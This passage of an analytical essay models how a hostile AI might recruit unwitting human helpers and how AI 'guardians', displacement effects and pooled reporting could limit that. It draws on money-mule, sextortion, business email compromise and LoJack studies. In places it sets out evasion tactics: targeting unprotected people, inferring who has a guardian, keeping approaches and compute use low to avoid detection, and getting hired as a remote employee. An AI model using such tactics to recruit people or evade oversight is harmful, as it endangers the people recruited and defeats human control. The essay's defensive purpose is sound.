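Migrants are another group often described as vulnerable. Oluwasanya (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, found that the strongest predictor of vulnerability to AI-enabled deception was having recently been the target of a scam. But the study's vulnerability index combined worry about scams, low confidence at spotting AI content, little effort to check suspicious messages, and having recently been a target, so being a target raised the score it was used to predict. The result therefore can't by itself show that criminals keep returning to the people they can fool.

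Confidence and checking, the two factors that seemed to protect people, have the same problem because both were part of the index. Of the factors outside the index, neither years spent abroad nor sending money home had a significant effect. The paper also cites research in which overconfidence made people more vulnerable to online fraud, so treating confidence as a defence is risky.

The survey had only 31 respondents, all graduates and almost all Nigerian, whom Oluwasanya found through friends and colleagues. It didn't measure whether anyone had been fooled. A migrant who isn't allowed to work legally might find an unexplained cash job hard to refuse, but a survey of settled professionals provides no evidence about that.

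### People whom criminals have recruited

Money mules are the closest large-scale comparison to Joel. They let criminals move stolen money through their bank accounts, sometimes without realising it. *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), a release from the British fraud prevention service Cifas, reports more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026. People under 30 accounted for 57% of these cases and people under 21 for 17%, while most victims of identity fraud were 61 or over. Only about a fifth of British adults are under 30, so adults under 30 were roughly five times as likely as older adults to appear in the mule figures.

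Cases rose by 69% in a year, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and a new category for recording them.

Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) lists lures such as fake jobs, "business opportunities", and overpayments to people who sell things online. People recruited this way may have no idea that they are moving stolen money. Others may know what they are doing but not that it is a crime. FF News' *New Research Reveals 65% of UK Money Mules Are Under 30* cites a Cifas finding that 22% of British adults thought it was legal to be a money mule, although the maximum sentence for money laundering is 14 years in prison. A guardian could easily correct this mistake, and a request to receive money and pass it on is a much clearer warning sign than a request to deliver a parcel.

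Criminals still need people to find the mules. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports that police in 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters in a 2023 operation. That is about 23 mules per recruiter, although the police may have been better at finding mules than recruiters. An AI could do much of the recruiters' work, because most of it is contacting and persuading strangers.

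Criminals also recruit young people online for violence. Riehle (2025), in *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service*, describes young people who carry out threats, assaults or killings for a fee, often on instructions from someone they deal with only online. An international task force led to 280 arrests in its first year, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026), and Euronews reports that the task force identified more than 1,400 people linked to such violence. Both totals can include people who organised the attacks, so they don't show how many young people were recruited. According to Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts*, the recruits include young adults with no criminal record, whom the police would have had little reason to watch.

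Money is only part of the attraction. In a statement in Albanian Daily News' *Eight Countries Launch Operational Taskforce to Tackle Violence-as-a-service*, Europol, the EU's police agency, lists the rewards as "money, status or a sense of belonging" and says that recruiters use memes and game-like tasks. An AI could offer all of this except real companions, and a teenager who knows his contacts only online might not notice that they aren't real.

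A teenager who takes money to attack a stranger knows he is committing a crime. If a hostile AI were the customer, he would still be an unwitting helper, because he wouldn't know whom he was serving. But a guardian's warning that the job was harmful would do little, since he already knows that. Guardians seem much better suited to protecting the mule who thinks he has found an office job.

European governments have also accused Russia of hiring strangers through messaging apps to commit arson and other sabotage. This is perhaps the closest match to a hostile AI's situation, because the organiser is far away, can't easily send its own people, and may not care whether recruits share its aims.

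None of this gives us q for young people. Suppose a recruiter sends 900 offers to people under 30 and 100 to older people, and one in ten accepts in both groups. Young people will make up 90% of the recruits even though they were no easier to recruit. Europol says criminals deliberately target the young. Recruiters have presumably learned who tends to say yes, so their choice of targets is some evidence of susceptibility. But Europol says they also use young people to shield themselves from the police. A hostile AI might not have that motive, and it could approach everyone.

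### Threats and loneliness

Some recruiters rely on force. The FBI says that criminal groups in Southeast Asia make trafficking victims run investment scams. A hostile AI with no people of its own couldn't lock anyone up, so it would have to threaten people remotely, as sextortionists do.

Young people are heavily exposed to this kind of threat. Where the complainant's age is known, people under 30 filed 52% of sextortion complaints in 2025, compared with 18% of all complaints. The criminals often demand more images instead of money, so they are already forcing victims to do things. The FBI is also investigating 764, an online group that coerces children into harming themselves and animals. Someone with that much control over a person could also make them run errands.

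Sextortion often starts with what looks like interest in a relationship. A guardian would have its best chance of helping at that point, because shame and fear often stop victims from asking for help later. A young person might find it easier to tell a guardian than a parent, if they trusted it to keep the secret.

Loneliness could make friendly approaches more effective, but the available figures point to different age groups. Young adults are more likely than older people to use chatbots for companionship. However, the FTC found that people aged 60 and over were 39% more likely than younger adults to report losing money to a romance scam, and the FBI received twice as many complaints about romance and similar scams from people in their fifties as from people in their twenties.

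Neither companion use nor romance fraud measures loneliness. Even if a survey found that people with AI companions were lonelier than others, it wouldn't show why. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, or long hours with a chatbot may leave less time for friends. An illness or a move to a new city could also lead to both loneliness and chatbot use. Following the same people over several years would help separate these explanations, and giving AI companions to a randomly chosen group would help more.

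If companion users are lonelier, an attacker can use a list of them to find lonely people without knowing which explanation is right. The explanation matters more to anyone trying to protect these users. If chatbots cause loneliness, using them less might make people harder to recruit. But if chatbots relieve it, taking them away might make people more open to a friendly recruiter.

We also don't know whether loneliness makes people easier to recruit. Europol's mention of belonging suggests it might, but loneliness wasn't among the traits Lopez linked to spiral personas, the chatbot characters whose users campaigned for them.

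### What this means for protecting "the vulnerable" first

The entries in this table are judgements based on the evidence so far, and nobody has measured most of them.

| Group | Likely coverage | Susceptibility | Usefulness to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | Low | Higher for fake officials, lower for job offers | Savings, a fixed address, some errands |
| Adults under 30 | Higher, but far from complete | Probably high for paid work and threats | Errands and bank accounts |
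| Teenagers | Unclear | Probably high for money, status and belonging | Errands, but few can sign a lease |
| People on low incomes | Fairly low | Plausibly high for paid errands | Errands, names and bank accounts |
| Isolated people | Varies widely | Plausibly high for friendship | Long-term help, with few people to tell |
| Employees with rare access | High at work, perhaps lower at home | Low for mass messages, higher for a patient approach | Very high, but only for some plans |

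Older people are probably both less likely to have an AI guardian and easier to recruit when the attacker poses as an official. The same is probably true of people on low incomes when the attacker offers paid errands. It is much less true of young adults, who use AI more than anyone else but also seem the most likely to take the jobs.

A group with fairly good coverage can still supply more helpers than one with poor coverage. Suppose a population of a million includes 200,000 people under 30 and 200,000 aged 65 or over, and everyone who uses chatbots has a perfect guardian. Suppose also that average susceptibility is 1 in 10,000 and that people under 30 are five times as susceptible as everyone else, a ratio borrowed from the mule figures. At the rates in Pew's survey, 68,000 people under 30 and 154,000 people aged 65 or over would be unprotected.

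The attacker could expect about 19 helpers from the unprotected young and 9 from the unprotected old, although there are more than twice as many unprotected old people. Protecting the rest of the young would therefore remove about twice as many helpers as protecting the rest of the old, and would take fewer than half as many guardians. The fivefold difference in recruitment rates is doubtful, because it partly reflects whom criminals choose to approach. But the unprotected young would supply more helpers than the unprotected old at any ratio above about 2.3.

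Giving guardians to older people first is still worth doing because it is a good way to prevent large fraud losses, but it would be a mistake to expect the same programme to stop recruitment. Planners who want to protect "the vulnerable" have to specify the threat, because the people vulnerable to fake officials differ from those vulnerable to offers of paid errands.

Even a plan that gave every young and old person a perfect guardian would leave out many people who are not usually considered vulnerable. In the example, 600,000 people are aged between 30 and 64. If about half of them had guardians, the rest would still supply around 17 helpers, so an attacker who needed only one would almost certainly succeed in finding one.

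### Do employees with rare access matter more?

If a plan depends on changing the settings of an important system, a thousand couriers can't do the work of one engineer. On this view, defenders should worry less about students and pensioners and more about a few thousand well-placed employees, many of whom already have good protection at work.

Fraud against companies gives this view some support. In business email compromise, a criminal may pose as a senior executive and get an employee to send company money. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about this in 2025, with losses of just over $3 billion. The deceived employee is very close to being an unwitting helper, because they use their position on the criminal's behalf and needn't lose any money of their own. People in their forties filed about four times as many of these complaints as people in their twenties. They are probably no more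 gullible, but more of them can approve a payment.

Many of these employees had some protection, since companies routinely use email filters and payment checks. Good average protection at work evidently doesn't rule out expensive failures. An employer's guardian may also cover only the work account, and a recruiter can write to the same person at home.

Other employees might not need to be deceived. In a survey Cifas published in May 2026, 13% of workers said they had sold their login details to a former colleague in the past year or knew someone who had. Cifas's headline described all of them as admitting to selling company logins. If 1 in 100 workers had sold a login and a dozen others knew about each sale, the survey could give the same 13%. But even 1% of a large company would be many people, and a guardian could do little about an employee who had decided to sell.

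An attacker might also get inside a company without recruiting an employee. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, apparently to gain access to company networks. A capable AI could try to get hired as a remote employee itself, and the person to protect would then be the hiring manager.

Employees with rare access should therefore be protected first against plans that need that access. The other groups still matter, because a plan to damage a building may need only someone to carry a parcel to it. The groups also overlap. The engineer whom a company protects most carefully may also be young, lonely and in debt, and may look for extra work in the evenings on a personal phone that the company doesn't protect.

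## Does protecting some people make the rest more attractive targets?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that a hostile AI is equally likely to approach people with and without guardians. But an AI that can see that Marta has a guardian, and can't talk to everyone, would do better to skip her and focus on people like Joel. This shift of attacks from protected targets to unprotected ones is called displacement. Economists worked out the theory for burglary decades ago, and several good studies of car theft have since tested it.

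### Iron bars and hidden safes

The economist Charles Clotfelter discussed how one potential victim's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of victims as a group in *Private security and the public safety* (1978). Shavell built a more detailed model of the same problem in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991). The model has no police. Each household decides how much to spend on protection, and each thief keeps breaking into houses until the effort of one more burglary outweighs what he expects to find.

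A thief can see iron bars from the street, so he may rob the house next door instead. Shavell calls this diversion. A safe can't divert anyone, because the thief discovers it only once he is inside. But if many households buy safes, thieves find less to steal on average and commit fewer burglaries. This deterrence also helps households without safes.

One safe hardly changes what thieves expect, so people have little reason to buy one for their neighbours' sake, and they buy fewer safes than they would if they could all agree on how many to buy. With iron bars, they may buy too few or too many. Bars on one house may be almost certain to send a thief elsewhere, while bars on every house might only halve the number of thefts. Owners pay for bars to send thieves elsewhere, but the neighbourhood as a whole benefits only from the drop in total thefts.

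Shavell doesn't count stolen goods as a loss to society, because the thief gains what the household loses. This part of his model fits recruitment badly, because a saboteur doesn't gain what the victim loses. Clotfelter counted theft itself as a loss, which fits recruitment better.

### When approaches are limited

Consider again a million reachable people with a susceptibility of 1 in 10,000, and suppose that 90% of them have perfect guardians. This time the AI can approach only 100,000 people.

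| Approaches the AI can make | Guardians | Unprotected people approached | Expected helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | None | 10% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 90%, visible | 100% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 90%, hidden | 10% | 1 |
| Enough for everyone | None | 100% | 100 |
| Enough for everyone | 90%, visible or hidden | 100% | 10 |

If the AI can see who has a guardian, it skips those 900,000 people and approaches everyone else. Each unprotected person is then ten times as likely to be approached as before, and the AI can still expect to recruit ten helpers. The guardians protect their owners but don't reduce total recruitment. If the AI can't see who has a guardian, nine in ten of its approaches are wasted on protected people.

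The last two rows are different because the AI never had to choose among targets. If an approach takes almost no effort, the AI has already contacted everyone, including Joel, as often as is worthwhile. Giving Marta a guardian frees some effort, but it isn't worth spending on anyone else. Recruitment attempts therefore aren't displaced onto unprotected people, and guardians reduce recruitment by as much as the basic formula predicts.

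Visible guardians begin to reduce recruitment only when there are fewer unprotected people than the AI can approach. That happens above 90% coverage for an AI limited to 100,000 approaches and above 99% for one limited to 10,000.

Hidden guardians also protect other people less reliably than hidden safes do. Shavell's thieves give up when burglary stops being worth the effort, but an AI that needs one courier may keep going until it finds one. Without guardians, that takes about 10,000 approaches on average, so the AI contacts roughly one person in a hundred. If 90% of people have hidden guardians, it takes about 100,000 approaches, and the AI contacts one person in ten. Visible guardians would cause the same tenfold increase in an unprotected person's chance of being contacted. Hiding the guardians helps Joel only if the extra 90,000 approaches are more than the AI can manage.

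### What could an AI run short of?

The cost of short conversations is unlikely to limit how many people a hostile AI can approach, since each cost at most 1.5 cents in the delivery-fee scam experiment. But if winning someone's trust took six months and 500 times as much text, it would cost about $7.50 per person at the same rate, or $7.5 million for a million people. A hostile AI with little money would have to choose whom to befriend, at least until prices fell further. It would also need many believable accounts, since one invented person can't plausibly have thousands of close friends.

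Computing power could be scarce even when it is cheap to buy, because an AI hiding on somebody else's servers has to keep its use low enough that nobody investigates the bill.

The cost of paying helpers limits how many people an AI can approach less than one might expect, because the AI pays only those who accept. A hundred helpers at $50 each cost $5,000 no matter how many people refuse. Money matters more for bribes to people with rare access, because an AI might be able to afford only one.

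The risk of exposure may be the tightest limit on how many people a hostile AI can approach. Suppose each approach has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an investigation that stops the plan. An AI that makes 10,000 approaches would then escape notice about 90% of the time, but one that makes a million would almost certainly be caught. The AI would have to limit its approaches even if it had the resources to make many more, and it would have a strong reason to avoid people with guardians, who are presumably more likely to report it.

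### The same tracker in two countries

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one, which made LoJack a good test of hidden protection.

*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) compared car theft across American cities as LoJack spread from Massachusetts in 1986 to 12 markets by the end of 1994. An NBER summary of an earlier draft, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), reports that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. LoJack can't have caused all of those falls, but rates of other crimes didn't change appreciably when it arrived, which suggests that it didn't merely coincide with a general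 fall in crime. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year, and that LoJack owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

Ayres and Levitt estimated that putting the LoJack tracking device in 2% of cars reduced theft by 60%. In the basic formula for guardians, covering 2% of people reduces recruitment by at most 2%.

LoJack, a transmitter hidden in a car, differs from a hidden safe because it helps police catch the thief. Police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had LoJack, and in Los Angeles the signals led them to 53 "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. Even if only 2% of cars have LoJack, a shop that handles 100 stolen cars a year has an 87% chance of receiving at least one that does. A guardian that silently deletes a message is more like the safe, because it wastes the sender's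 time but doesn't help anyone catch the sender.

Thieves in Mexico could tell which cars had LoJack, because Ford fitted it free in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised those models heavily. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars before and after the programme began. Ford charged the same price everywhere, so the results don't merely reflect cautious drivers choosing to pay for protection.

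Theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without LoJack, theft of the same models rose by about 22 a year, with the increase concentrated in the nearest states, so roughly 18% of the reduction was displaced. Because the unprotected group was much smaller, this fairly small shift increased its thefts by 52%.

Displacement could be higher than this. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models, but the estimates for those models are very imprecise. In the LoJack states, they are compatible with anything from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more, and 165 more would cancel the whole benefit. An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro 2008), concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. The direction of the effect seems much more certain than its size.

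### Immobilisers and older cars

An electronic immobiliser stops an engine from starting without its key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998, so millions of protected and unprotected cars shared the roads for years. A thief couldn't see the device but could often guess whether a car had one, because Dutch number plates reveal roughly how old a car is and some models changed shape at about the time the rule took effect. The Peugeot 205, for instance, never had an immobiliser as standard, and its replacement, the 206, arrived in 1998.

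*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) followed 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. An immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%, while the risk for older cars without one rose by about 26%, though the second estimate is imprecise. The paper subtracts one from the other to get a net reduction of 46%, which treats the two groups of cars as equal in size. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), puts the net reduction at 40%.

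Thefts seem to have shifted less to cars built just before the change than to older ones, perhaps because thieves mistook the newer cars for protected ones. The data were too limited to be sure. If this is right, an unprotected person who looks like someone with a guardian would get some of the benefit of having one.

*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a British Home Office report, looked at the spread of car immobilisers in seven nations. It took 8 to 14 years for half the cars in each nation to have one. In the five years before that point, the change in thefts ranged from a 33% fall in England and Wales to a 9% rise in Sweden and Australia. In the five years after it, thefts fell by 34% to 46% in all seven nations.

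This resembles the case of visible guardians, where partial coverage achieves little while attackers still have plenty of unprotected targets. Kriven and Ziersch (2007), in *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia*, found that thieves there had turned to older cars without immobilisers. But car crime in several of these nations rose and fell with other crimes that immobilisers couldn't have affected, so 50% is not a reliable threshold even for cars. For guardians, the threshold would depend on how many people the hostile AI could approach.

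Some thieves changed their methods instead of their targets. They broke into houses to take car keys or robbed drivers, which did more harm than stealing a parked car. A hostile AI that kept encountering guardians might similarly replace friendly offers with threats, or phone people instead of writing to them.

### How often does crime move?

Protecting some targets often does not displace crime to others. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of practical crime prevention, such as better locks and lighting, that allowed some check on whether crime had moved. Of the 574 observations in these evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed the opposite, with places or people outside the scheme also becoming safer. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues found that focused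 policing seemed more likely to spread benefits than to displace crime. After a Dutch building code made new homes harder to enter, Vollaard and van Ours found no evidence that burglars had moved on to older ones.

The 26% is a count of observations and doesn't measure how much crime moved in each. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or its opposite, and the totals are only a general guide to how likely each is. Still, a quarter of observations is too many to ignore, and some cases are severe. Marginal Revolution's *When defense is not a public good* (2020) reproduces the abstract of a study by Vikram Maheshri and Giovanni Mastrobuoni of Italian bank robberies over a decade. A security guard made a robbery 35–40% less likely, but additional robberies at unguarded banks nearby offset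 more than half of that reduction. Robbers can easily see which banks have guards, and another bank suits them just as well.

Human criminals also have limits that a hostile AI might not share. A thief who has spent years learning to start old Peugeots without a key may not know how to do anything else, and he can't be in two cities on the same evening. Van Ours and Vollaard say displacement is often limited partly because criminals need time and effort to learn to exploit a new kind of opportunity. An AI could move from one person to the next in seconds, and to a new language almost as fast. If there is any limit on how many approaches it can make, protecting some people would probably shift more of those approaches to the rest than these studies suggest.

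### Why fraudsters ignore most easy targets

Fraudsters have long been able to email nearly everyone, yet most people with poor security get through a year unharmed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain this by arguing that an attack on a large population has to pay for itself on average, so working on some people isn't enough. In their example, people who use their dog's name as a bank password are easy to rob, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the few accounts this opened were worth. So the attack never happens, and the people with those passwords stay safe.

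Herley took this further in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Sending the first email takes a scammer almost no effort, but handling each reply takes work, and most people who reply to a plausible story become suspicious before they pay. A ridiculous story puts those people off at the start, so the scammer wastes no time on them. The few who still answer are the most likely to send money.

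In an invented example of why this pays, a scammer sends a million emails, spends $20 of labor on each reply, and collects $1,000 from each victim.

| Story | Replies | Victims | Profit with human labour | Profit at 1.5 cents per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 100 | −$100,000 | $99,850 |
| Ridiculous | 200 | 50 | $46,000 | $49,997 |

Only the ridiculous story makes money when humans answer the replies. If an AI answers them, the plausible story does better, and its 50 extra victims are people whose caution used to protect them. By reducing the labour of conversation, AI could therefore remove much of the need for this kind of selection. It would also take an AI very little effort to find the name of a dog that appears all over its owner's social media.

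Herley calculated that a tenfold fall in the share of people worth attacking could reduce the number of victims a thousandfold, because finding them among everyone else would no longer be profitable. Hidden guardians on 90% of the population would cause a tenfold fall. That would greatly benefit the unprotected, but it depends on false leads being expensive, and for an AI they may not be. A hostile AI may not need to make a profit either, since it can lose money on every other conversation if all it wants is one parcel delivered.

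An AI trying to avoid exposure would still benefit from being selective about whom it recruits. Talking to a doubtful person takes little effort, but that person may go to the police. An odd, badly explained offer might put off the people most likely to ask questions and leave those who don't much care what the job involves.

### Could an AI tell who has a guardian?

Some guardians would be easy for attackers to detect. When an Android phone hangs up on a caller who is pretending to be a bank, the caller can infer that the phone is protected. A guardian that asks strangers for proof of identity would also be obvious.

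An AI could often guess who has a guardian without any such signal. In Mexico, thieves didn't have to find the transmitter, because they could guess from a car's model and which state it was in whether it had one. A hostile AI might know someone's age, employer or make of phone, and it could infer from the surveys described earlier that a retired person is much less likely to have a guardian than a student. If one phone maker installed guardians on all its new phones and advertised this, it would repeat Ford's arrangement.

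Even well-hidden guardians may help a hostile AI find unprotected people, because they change who replies to it. Suppose 90% of a million people have a guardian, and the AI sends everyone a friendly opening message. If 10% of unprotected people reply, but only 1% of people with guardians do, the AI receives 10,000 replies from unprotected people and 9,000 from protected ones. Unprotected people are a tenth of those it wrote to but more than half of those who replied. The AI can then focus its long conversations on the people who replied, without knowing whether any particular person has a guardian.

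A guardian could hide its presence by letting the conversation start and warning its owner only when the stranger asks for something. The hostile AI would then waste more of its effort on protected people, but by that time the owner might have grown fond of the stranger and find the warning harder to accept. A guardian could instead reply to the stranger itself, in its owner's style. This would hide the guardian well, though honest strangers would also find themselves talking to a machine. If the message service screened messages for all its users, the hostile AI could not detect any difference between them, but the protection would no longer be partial.

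The people who buy and sell guardians have little reason to hide them. Shavell observed that owners will try to make hidden protection visible, for example by putting a car alarm sticker in the window, because they benefit when the thief goes elsewhere. LoJack's makers avoided stickers because they were selling the recovery of stolen cars, and a thief who knew about the transmitter could try to defeat it. A company that sells a guardian, by contrast, promises that its customers will be left alone, so a badge on Marta's profile would suit both her and the company.

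Joel might then copy the badge. Shavell notes that an alarm sticker works only if drivers without the alarm can't get one, since thieves would otherwise soon learn to ignore it. Fake badges would make visible guardians partly hidden again, which could be good for everybody except those who had paid for visible protection. But some people would still give themselves away when they replied to an opening message, even if they had a badge.

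### More danger for Joel or more helpers for the AI?

Protecting some people is likely to shift a hostile AI's attention to the rest when the AI can approach only a limited number of people, can tell roughly who is protected, and can use an unprotected person in place of a protected one. Mass offers of simple errands may not meet the first condition, because the AI can make them to everyone. Recruitment through long friendships is more likely to meet all three, as is any campaign that has to avoid notice.

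Even then, a greater risk to each unprotected person doesn't necessarily mean more helpers in total. In the earlier example of 300 engineers who can change an important system, if the AI has time to court 30 of them and each has a 1% chance of giving in, it has a 26% chance of recruiting somebody when nobody has a guardian. If 295 of the engineers have perfect and visible guardians, the AI courts the other five. Each of those five is now certain to be courted, up from a 10% chance, but the AI's chance of recruiting somebody drops to 5% because it has only five people to try.

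With a larger population, the AI doesn't run out of unprotected people to approach. In the first example, visible guardians on 90% of people left the total at ten helpers and moved the risk onto the unprotected. A government could reasonably object to a programme that made poorer people ten times as likely to hear from a hostile AI, even if the number of helpers stayed the same.

Partial protection can also increase the total number of helpers an AI recruits. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a tenth of the million people have a susceptibility of 5.5 in 10,000 and the rest have 0.5 in 10,000. An AI that makes 100,000 approaches at random expects ten helpers. If everyone outside the susceptible tenth then gets a visible, perfect guardian, the AI can see who is unprotected. It makes all 100,000 approaches to them and expects 55 helpers.

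This happens only if the AI couldn't already find those people. An AI that could identify them from their public posts would have recruited its 55 helpers even if nobody had a guardian. Who gets protected first matters in both cases. If only the susceptible tenth get visible guardians, the AI has to recruit from the other 900,000 people and can expect only five helpers.

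## Can protected people shelter the unprotected?

LoJack also protected drivers who didn't buy it, because its signal led police to the thieves. Marta's guardian could protect Joel in a similar way if it reported the parcel job to someone able to stop the sender before Friday. Guardians could also shelter other people if helpers recruit their friends, because a protected friend ends the chain of recruitment, much as a vaccinated child ends a chain of infection. Reporting is more promising because a hostile AI can message Joel directly and doesn't need his friends to reach him.

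### If one report could end the campaign

Suppose a hostile AI approaches people at random, one after another, and the first report ends its campaign. To keep the sums simple, assume that guardians always protect their owners. Each approach then has a chance s of gaining a helper and a chance a of triggering a report:

s = (1 − c) × q

a = c × d

Here c is coverage, q is susceptibility, and d is the chance that a guardian reports an approach to its owner. Most approaches lead to neither a helper nor a report, and the AI moves on to the next person. Among the approaches that lead to one or the other, a share s / (s + a) gain a helper. An attacker who needs k helpers has to find them all before the first report, so its chance of success is

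(s / (s + a))^k

The table uses invented values of q = 0.01 and d = 0.1.

| Coverage | One helper needed | Three needed | Three needed, AI avoids 99% of people with guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 11% | 97% |
| 50% | 9% | under 0.1% | 75% |
| 90% | 1% | under 0.001% | 15% |

Even if half the population has no guardian, an attacker who needs three helpers has almost no chance of finding them before someone's guardian reports the attempt.

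Reports help even more when people are hard to recruit. At q = 1 in 10,000, the value in most of the earlier examples, the AI needs about 10,000 approaches to find one helper. With only 2% coverage, about 200 of those approaches go to people with guardians, and about 20 trigger a report, which is enough to keep an attacker who needs one helper below a 5% chance of success. Without reports, the defenders needed 99.95% coverage to achieve this.

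Reporting also makes imperfect guardians less of a problem. If everyone has a guardian that stops 95% of attempts, the attacker has a 99% chance of finding a helper among a million people. That chance drops below 0.01% if the guardians also report one approach in ten and one report is enough to stop the attacker.

As the last column of the table shows, the AI's chance of finding helpers depends heavily on whether it approaches people who have guardians. If it can avoid 99% of them, its chance of finding three helpers at 50% coverage rises from under 0.1% to about 75%. If it can avoid 90%, its chance is 12.5%. Visible guardians are therefore also bad for Joel because they help the AI avoid the people most likely to report it. Guardians that share an AI model could also simultaneously fail to raise the alarm.

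### What has to happen to a report

Someone with the power to act on reports has to collect them from many people, and probably can't act on the first one. Most alarms about odd jobs would be false, as in the earlier example, so a marketplace that banned every sender after one report would mostly ban honest employers. A malicious person could also shut down a rival's business with a single false report. But the AI can keep recruiting while the marketplace waits. In the table's example at 50% coverage, the AI gains about one helper for every ten reports, so a marketplace that waits for 50 reports gives it time to find about five.

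The report also has to stop the whole campaign, because if it closes only one account, the AI can open another and carry on. At 50% coverage, the AI would lose about 30 accounts while finding three helpers, which it might tolerate. To do better, defenders would have to recognise the same plan under a new name, perhaps from a delivery address or a payment account, or find the AI itself.

Reports need a fast response because a real AI needn't approach people one at a time. If it makes 10,000 approaches before anyone acts on a report, it can expect about 50 helpers at 50% coverage. A report could still help when people have agreed to a job but haven't yet done it. Joel's parcel, for example, isn't due until Friday, so a report on Tuesday could help if the message service warned everyone the sender had written to.

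### How well does pooled reporting work today?

Britain already has a large public system for pooling reports of scams. Since 2020, people have been able to forward suspicious emails to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Tetbury Town Council's *55 million suspicious emails reported by the public* (2026) gives totals of 55.7 million reports and 250,000 scams removed up to June 2026, or about 220 reports for each scam removed. The NCSC's totals in November 2025 were 48 million and 237,000, so the ratio between those dates was closer to 600. The totals are rounded, and many of the newer reports may concern scams the NCSC already knew about.

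The NCSC may act on an early report and receive the rest later, so these ratios don't mean that 220 people have to complain before it acts. But if a recruiter kept operating through 220 reports, it would gain about 22 helpers in the table's example at 50% coverage.

Removal seems to have become much faster. In 2020, 10% of reported scams were gone within an hour of the report and 40% within a day, according to Police Professional's *One million scam reports in just two months*. By 2022, the NCSC was removing reported web addresses within six hours on average. Netcraft, which carries out removals for the NCSC, made 1.2 million takedowns in the past year and removed more than half of phishing addresses within an hour, according to its report *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026). The three figures measure different things, and the last comes from the contractor itself. Removal within an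 hour would be fast enough to save many victims, since a study cited in *DarkDNS* (2024) found that the average phishing campaign took 21 hours to reach its last victim.

Someone has to notice a scam before anyone can remove it. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between a criminal registering a web address for phishing and a blocklist detecting it. Some of those addresses were probably unused for much of that time, so the time from first attack to detection may be far shorter.

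The closest existing parallel to Marta protecting Joel is a British service called Share and Defend. Computer Weekly reports that it combines public reports with data from security companies and passes the results to internet providers, which block dangerous sites for their customers in near real time. It has blocked almost a billion early-stage attacks and attempts to visit such sites. Customers can benefit without reporting anything or knowing that the service exists. A later Computer Weekly article notes that each member organisation chooses which sites to block, so the protection may depend on the provider.

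Blocking phishing websites works well because a campaign usually sends its victims to a few sites, and blocking those protects everybody. But a recruiter may need only a conversation, without a website to block, and an AI can word every message differently. Britons can report suspicious calls and texts to 7726, and Ofcom's *What to do about a scam call, text or message* explains that this may lead to the sender's number being blocked, though a hostile AI could then use another number.

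Many people don't report scams because they don't know how. In a 2021 Ofcom survey, about 79% of mobile users hadn't heard of 7726, although 81% agreed that reporting messages was helpful, according to DIGIT. Awareness may have improved since then. A guardian could send reports automatically, which might make d much higher than for people acting alone.

Automatic reports could also help when a suspicion is too weak to justify a warning. If 40 guardians each report an odd but harmless-looking errand, a service that pools the reports might find that all 40 errands concern the same building. Pooling reports is one of the few ways to detect a plan that an AI has divided among strangers. However, it would also send details of many innocent jobs and conversations to a central service, and some owners would refuse.

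### When helpers recruit helpers

Joel might tell a friend about his easy new job, and the friend might want one too. Let R be the average number of people each helper would recruit in a population without guardians. Guardians reduce this to R × (1 − c × e), where e is their effectiveness. If the result is below 1, each round of recruits tends to be smaller than the one before, and the chain dies out. That happens when coverage is above

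(1 − 1/R) / e

With R = 1.5 and e = 0.9, the threshold is 37%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to find the coverage needed for herd immunity, the point at which a disease can no longer spread widely. For a measles vaccine that is 95% effective, *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* gives a threshold of 87.7% if each case would infect six others and nearly 100% if each would infect 19.

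Nobody knows R for recruitment by AI. Spiral personas spread partly through users who posted prompts for others to try, but we don't know how many others each of those users brought in.

Even a chain that dies out can produce several helpers. At 50% coverage, each helper in the example recruits an average of 0.825 others, so one initial helper leads to an average of about 5.7 helpers, including the first. Health officials might be satisfied with outbreaks that end on their own, but a chain of this size might be enough for an attacker who needs five helpers.

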